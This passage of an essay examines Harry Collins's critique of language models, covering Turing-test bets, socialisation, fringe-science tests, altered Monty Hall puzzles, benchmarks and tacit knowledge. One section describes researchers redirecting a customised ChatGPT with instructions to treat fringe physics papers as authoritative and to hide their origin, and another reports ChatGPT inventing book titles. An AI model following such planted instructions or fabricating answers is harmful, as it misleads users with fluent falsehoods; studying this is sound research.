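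None of the experiments above meets these terms, so none settles the bet. Two hours with one candidate is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest conversations. Long interviews should make it harder for a machine to stay consistent and to get by with vague answers. But they may help less than people expect. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between the length of a conversation and how often judges were right, although few of the conversations were very long.

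When BCS asked about Kurzweil's date, Collins said he couldn't foresee a way for a machine to pass by 2029, "if it's a good enough Turing test". He said this before large language models could hold conversations like the Finnish ones. Kurzweil's side of the bet now looks a good deal stronger, though a machine that fools volunteers who ask five questions could still fail against three determined judges.

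### Who moved the goalposts

AI researchers often complain that critics move the goalposts. Whenever a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, the researchers say, critics decide that it didn't after all. Collins accepts that something has gone wrong if critics keep doing this, but he blames the enthusiasts. He thinks they should be the first to say what their machines still can't do, as he believes physicists would.

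The complaint against Collins is fair in the case of Winograd schemas. In the same 2021 paper, he called them a "decisive" test of existing machines and said that a score of 90% made no difference to his argument. He shouldn't have given much weight to low scores if high ones wouldn't affect his argument. The test's creators have a similar problem, since they had promoted the schemas as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test.

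Other critics had objected well before any machine succeeded, so they did not change the standard after the result. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find brute-force techniques for one narrow kind of problem. The computer scientist Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

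Collins also kept to the demanding Turing test he described in 2018. In 2021 he wrote that a pass would persuade him that machines had simulated human intelligence, on the one condition that developers did not rely on tricks to convince an audience. But he never said how long the test should last, how many judges it needs or what counts as a trick. It is unclear, for example, whether a persona is a trick. People play roles in the imitation game too, and Collins himself pretended to be a physicist. But he had to answer technical questions, and a persona that permits evasive answers lets a machine avoid them.

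Collins also told BCS that AI would not reach Level III "by the current means". The models in these experiments still rely on deep learning from huge amounts of text, with far more computing power than in 2018 and some additional training methods. If one of them passed under rules as strict as Kurzweil and Kapor's, his forecast would be wrong, and by his own account he would have to say so. For the test to be fair, Collins and the developers would need to agree on the judges, the length and the permitted instructions before anyone saw the answers.

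## Collins's argument applied to large language models

For most of his career, Collins could point to machines that failed as soon as somebody questioned them properly. Fluent language models have removed much of that evidence, so since 2024 he has focused less on how machines talk and more on how they learned to. He welcomes the move from older AI programs, which followed rules that programmers had extracted from people, to language models, which learn a society's language from what its members write. He thinks language models succeed because this is much closer to socialisation than anything AI developers had tried before, but he objects that it still isn't close enough.

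### Learning from the internet

Collins divides human socialisation into three rough stages. At home, small children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts. At school, they learn to write and pick up some technical ideas. In higher education or an apprenticeship, they learn a specialist's language and skills. A language model starts from written text, which Collins places most of the way through the school stage, without first going through the home stage.

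Collins thinks a child's early years matter because they teach the child what truth is. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child could not learn names and might never find out that there is a stable world to describe. He speculates (his own word) that this consistency is the first lesson in telling the truth, and so the first part of a moral compass. The lesson works because a family is small and lets in few other voices. The internet has every opinion alongside its opposite. Nearly everyone there writes fluently, so a model learns fluent language, but they have no similar agreement on what is true.

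Collins gives the example of asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his, all with the same confidence. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The child would be conscious, but Collins thinks that, like the program, it would form no stable picture of the world. If he is right, the program fabricates because of how it was trained, not because it lacks consciousness or understanding, so his argument doesn't depend on Searle's.

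Developers try to make up for this later. After a model has learned from text, people rank its answers, and developers train it further towards the ones those people prefer. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the developers to surrogate parents. He worries that the model's values then depend on whoever owns the company.

His account of early childhood is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it, and many people with consistent parents still become liars. Fabricated answers also have a simpler explanation. If training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know", a model will learn to guess. Collins and three co-authors have since called this habit a "response imperative", in a 2026 paper that lists 13 weaknesses of language models. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models*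 (2026), they blame the lack of a "classroom sensibility", a sense people develop early in life of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. But if a developer changed only the rewards and the fabrications mostly stopped, the lack of a childhood would look much less important.

A referee told Collins that his 2024 paper was out of date before it appeared, because a newer version of ChatGPT had not made the same mistakes about his publications. Collins replied that this might be chance, or a patch that checked titles against a list. He said that if developers had found a general cure, he would want to know how it worked, and his paper would have drawn attention to the right problem. He also admitted that he wasn't up to date with the technology and would have no chance of passing an imitation game about it. His position is reasonable for a critic, but it means that better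 performance alone won't change his mind.

Collins argues that a better socialisation is a narrower one. This conflicts with the usual case for scale, because a larger training run takes in more text from more places. But developers filter their training text and give more weight to sources they consider good, which is a little like what parents do. A larger run therefore need not be less selective, though people still have to make the selection.

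### How physicists decide what to ignore

Collins sees the same narrowness in research science, where small groups of people who trust one another work out new ideas by talking. Collins and Thorne describe scientific knowledge as moving from this talk, through argument and growing consensus, to settled text. For example, in Collins's first study, scientists who built a laser from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor as that group did, upside down in a frame above the top electrode. This kept one of the wires short, which turned out to be essential, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. The explanation appeared in print only later, and until then a machine that learned from print could not have learned it.

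Collins and Thorne's main evidence about closed groups comes from a study that Collins published in 2014. He sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard detectors, in which laser light travels through a vacuum, could not do what physicists claimed. One of the gravitational-wave physicists called the paper "professionally done" and said the professor knew how to write a scientific paper. They still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. Collins compiled eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. The right-hand column covers whether a machine could find each reason in writing.

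| Reason for ignoring the paper | Is there a written trace? |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Only indirectly, in what physicists cite |
| Something about the style | Yes, in the wording of mainstream and fringe papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, in citation records |
| They had never heard of the author | Partly, but not in the case of people known from meetings |
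| They had never come across this or a similar article by him | Partly, in publication lists |
| He had achieved little in science | Mostly, in publications and citations |
| The paper and journal kept citing the same small circle | Yes, in reference lists |
| It was a typical anti-relativity paper, long after that argument was over | Yes, in earlier disputes |

Collins and Thorne stress that these judgements are almost entirely tacit. They grant that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but say physicists wouldn't accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of relevance, because it would rule out every new idea. But the physicists took much the same risk. One mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein" and ignored the paper anyway. The argument is much stronger for an idea that a respected colleague has only mentioned over coffee, because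 a machine would have nothing to count. Collins and Thorne don't report making the obvious comparison, which would have been to give the paper to a language model and ask whether it deserved attention.

### Chatbots supplied with fringe papers

A related experiment shows how easily people can redirect a model. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) used papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. Two physicists on the team chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. This took them about ten hours for each subject. The team uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. They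 did not retrain the model.

The same two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. For example, the altered version accepted that LIGO had detected something but denied that it was a ripple in spacetime. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

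This result is a good warning about chatbots that somebody else has set up. It is weaker evidence that a model can't tell fringe science from the mainstream, because the ordinary version distinguished them quite well and the altered one was following instructions. A physicist could follow the same instructions and would know that the answers were wrong. The marks don't show whether the model had any equivalent of that knowledge.

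Collins and colleagues also report a test without fringe papers, which is more damaging to the models. They asked several models to write up an invented discovery, a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. The limit on neutron stars is in ordinary textbooks, so the models probably had the information but failed to object, whereas a physicist would have stopped at the first sentence. This failure fits the "response imperative" better than it fits a lack of access to physicists' conversations.

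### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested a different weakness with the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two each hold a goat. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. The contestant may now switch to B. Switching is better, because A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, which leaves B with a two-in-three chance.

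In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors are made of glass. The contestant can see the car, so calculating probabilities is pointless, but ChatGPT still recommended switching, as in the standard puzzle. About a year later, language models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne think this is probably because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

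They therefore needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the Monty Hall game with a car and two goats. The survivors may have no petrol for the car, while a goat would provide milk and meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one, or take the goat in box C if the rules allow it.

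All 20 models recommended switching to B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Collins and Thorne also got 14 replies from people. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten all said the contestant might want a goat, though two of them got the probabilities wrong.

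The difference would be striking even if none of the four people whose replies were discarded had thought of the goat, since the score would still be ten out of 14 people against none out of 20 models. But Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, while the models got the question without this preparation. Anyone who has just heard the answer will suspect that the apocalypse is there for a reason. The models were also not 20 independent cases, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini.

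The models' answer is also easier to defend than it looks, because the survivors have agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the car is the prize. Most people who set such puzzles want the mathematics and would not welcome a remark about goat's milk. Recognising that this questioner wanted something else is a social judgement, much like Collins's rounding of his height to 175 centimetres. Only the people made that judgement, so the experiment does support Collins's argument, although the missing contrast with the original puzzle may explain part of the difference.

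### When a familiar answer crowds out the question

Collins and Thorne call it "overshadowing" when a model gives the standard answer to a changed question because people have written so much about the standard version. They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may trigger its death. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o said 50%. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both. GPT-4o gave a complicated plan with return trips, as though the farmer also had a wolf and a cabbage, as he does in an old puzzle.

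By this account, a model can fail either because too little has been written about a question or because too much has been written about a similar one. People make the second kind of mistake too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many will answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. But few would give a dead cat an even chance of being alive, so the models of that period were more vulnerable to this kind of mistake than people are.

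### Did the models improve, or did people write the answers down?

Collins and Thorne use these cases to support a rival explanation of progress in AI. They argue that when a model suddenly solves a puzzle it used to fail, people have usually written the solution down in the meantime, or developers have inserted it. The model's ability to reason need not have changed, so it will fail again on the next new puzzle. They accept that bigger models and better training can improve performance, and say they are explaining only one class of apparent improvements. But they conclude more broadly that "LLMs seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer."

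One of Collins and Thorne's own observations counts against the stronger version of the argument. Collins tried a puzzle with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, so the contestant could tell where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, though probably nobody had published that version. They say that how it did this "remains a puzzle". An obvious possibility is that ChatGPT had learned something more general from the glass-door version, or from other text, and applied it to a new case, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

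The explanation is also hard to test with a published puzzle. Collins and Thorne published theirs in April 2026, a year after the tests, and expected models to solve it within a year or two because people would by then have discussed it. That result would fit their explanation, but continued failure would fit the claim that models don't reason. To find out who is right, somebody would have to write many altered puzzles, keep them secret, and try them on successive generations of models.

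A deeper difficulty applies to Collins in particular, because he has argued for decades that human knowledge is collective and that individuals get it from their society. Most people who know the right answer to the Monty Hall problem read it somewhere. A machine that picks up solutions once people have worked them out is doing what he says people do. Collins and Thorne notice this but say they are not engaging with the claim that increased understanding in humans consists of exactly this. Their explanation needs an answer to that claim. Without one, they have shown only that models pick up solutions late, which is a much smaller failing than having no intelligence of their own.

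### Problems whose answers were not in print

Some recent tests come close to the secret puzzles that the argument requires. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, scores models on games it has not published. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

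Developers could have practised on similar games, and scores depend heavily on the harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing a long session, so part of that performance is human engineering. But a harness that keeps better track of a game doesn't give the model a written solution, and published answers can't easily explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Collins and Thorne's claim that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked" is too strong.

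Mathematics gives a similar result. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with mostly unpublished answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the last one no AI had solved. It is a less clean test because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to part of it. The theorems needed for a solution may also be published even when the solution isn't, but that is equally true for a human mathematician.

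Collins and Thorne's explanation is sometimes right. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about. Collins and Thorne call this kind of work librarianship and accept that models are becoming better at it than people.

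Copying existing text can't explain a later case. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 somebody used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. No library had the counterexample, and a short calculation is enough to check it. The paper also reports a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that Collins might welcome. Tao says that people who prompt a model for such a result often can't answer questions about it or give talks, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. A proof can be correct without these exchanges, but other mathematicians need them to learn from the proof and build on it.

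The games and the mathematics are evidence only about reasoning. They have fixed rules and a definite right answer, and Collins had already accepted that machines could excel under those conditions. He and Thorne call the parts of science that suit machines for similar reasons "hypernormal", because researchers there agree so completely on their methods that progress means solving set puzzles. The category is useful as long as they decide beforehand which fields belong in it, because if they count a field as hypernormal on the grounds that a machine has succeeded in it, no success can count against their argument.

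### Research judgement and persuasion

Two other studies come closer to social understanding, but their results differ. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers then judged the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

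Collins would expect this. Knowing how to run an experiment is different from knowing what people in a field will find convincing, which he thinks researchers learn from one another. But the study covered only two cases, and a rejection can also mean that the reasoning was poor. The authors had their own answers to compare with the agents', which may have made them stricter. The study is decent evidence that engineering skill isn't enough for research, but weak evidence about why.

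Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) is the hardest of these results to reconcile with Collins's argument. In their experiments, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Nobody had written down in advance how to persuade each person. Persuading someone usually means noticing what they care about and adjusting to it, which is close to repair and to judging what words will mean to a listener.

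Persuading people may take less social understanding than it seems to, however. A machine never tires and can produce a relevant fact for almost any objection, so it might win partly through the quantity of its arguments. Persuading a stranger to donate is also different from convincing a group of physicists that an unknown professor's paper deserves their time. And Collins himself thinks machines without a moral compass are convincing, which is why he fears them. Still, if models can be this persuasive with people they know nothing about, his claim that text can't teach social understanding needs to be narrower.

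### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Another reply to Collins is that models already have tacit knowledge. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) says that models can encode implicit rules and cultural nuances from large amounts of text, although it also says that people barely put tacit knowledge into text. Budding makes a much more exact case in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nothing in it states the rule but some structure inside it produces the behaviour the rule describes.

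Davies set three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning, so that a system which had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
- Inputs with the same meaning must have some property in common that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet the last condition, because the networks represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that the representations only need to be close together. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which may be enough for the model to process them the same way.

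Her evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a few of its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly held when they rephrased the question and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. If the model had only memorised separate sentences, changing one should not have affected the others.

Budding is careful about how much this proves. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts. Later researchers also found that changing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the fact may not be stored where Meng and colleagues thought. The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that models only repeat familiar strings of words.

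Budding's work doesn't address Collins's main claim or discuss him. Its example, the location of the Eiffel Tower, is about as explicit as human knowledge gets. For Davies, knowledge is tacit because of how a system stores it, whereas for Collins, collective knowledge is tacit because a group holds it and keeps changing it. A model could have a great deal of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still be years out of date on what physicists think of a colleague. Chuma and colleagues, two of whom belong to the company that sells the computer memory they designed, make a similar distinction about that memory. They think it reproduces some features of tacit knowledge but lacks the collective kind. Budding's method could be useful here if researchers applied it to manners. They could look for a single mechanism that sets how formal to be with a stranger, and test whether it works across languages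 and situations.

### Whether speech, memory and long use would count as socialisation

Collins and Thorne's case depends heavily on models having no access to conversation, a practical limit that developers could remove, since models can already handle speech. Collins and Thorne accept that conversation could teach models more of the tacit knowledge that scientists share, but they think it would be dangerous to give models access to all of it. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions. A model that learned from everybody's conversations would have no such restriction, and developers would find it very hard to correct afterwards.

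They do imagine a more selective arrangement, in which a model joins a group of gravitational-wave physicists and learns from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins also lacks. This is a strange requirement, since physicists in his field couldn't tell his answers from a colleague's. If he could get that far without the apprenticeship, a machine might too.

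Recordings alone would probably not satisfy Collins, because a model could not join in the conversations. If it could, keeping notes would help it remember, for example, that a physicist had called its suggestion naive the week before. But unless developers also trained the model on its conversations, it would have to check its notes to know whom to take seriously, and a person who had to do that would not seem much like a member of the group. A model that spent years in the same group and was regularly trained on its conversations there would meet most of Collins's conditions for learning a practice through talk.

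In 2024 Collins wrote that a machine would also have to be "brought up" in a regular family, with speech and the ability to recognise objects, to get a humanlike moral compass. He thought the necessary technology was no longer out of reach, and that computers were more promising candidates than the chimpanzees researchers had tried to teach language. But he has no evidence that the order of the stages matters for a machine as it does for a person, who can't easily go through childhood after university. Developers can train a model on anything at any time.

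Researchers could test part of this by having one copy of a model take part in a physics group's meetings for a year, with regular training on what was said, and training another copy only on what the group wrote. Both copies would then predict which of a set of new papers, including a few from the fringe, the group would take seriously. Physicists would mark the answers without knowing which copy had produced them. If the copy that attended the meetings did clearly better, Collins would be right that talk teaches something that text does not, but wrong if he thought a machine couldn't learn it. If the two scored equally, high marks would suggest that text had been enough, and low marks would suggest that neither had learned what a human newcomer would.

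Collins and Thorne like the idea of such experiments because researchers could vary a machine's upbringing in ways that would be unethical with a child. More computing power would help with the training, but the physicists would also have to let the machine into their meetings and talk freely in front of it.
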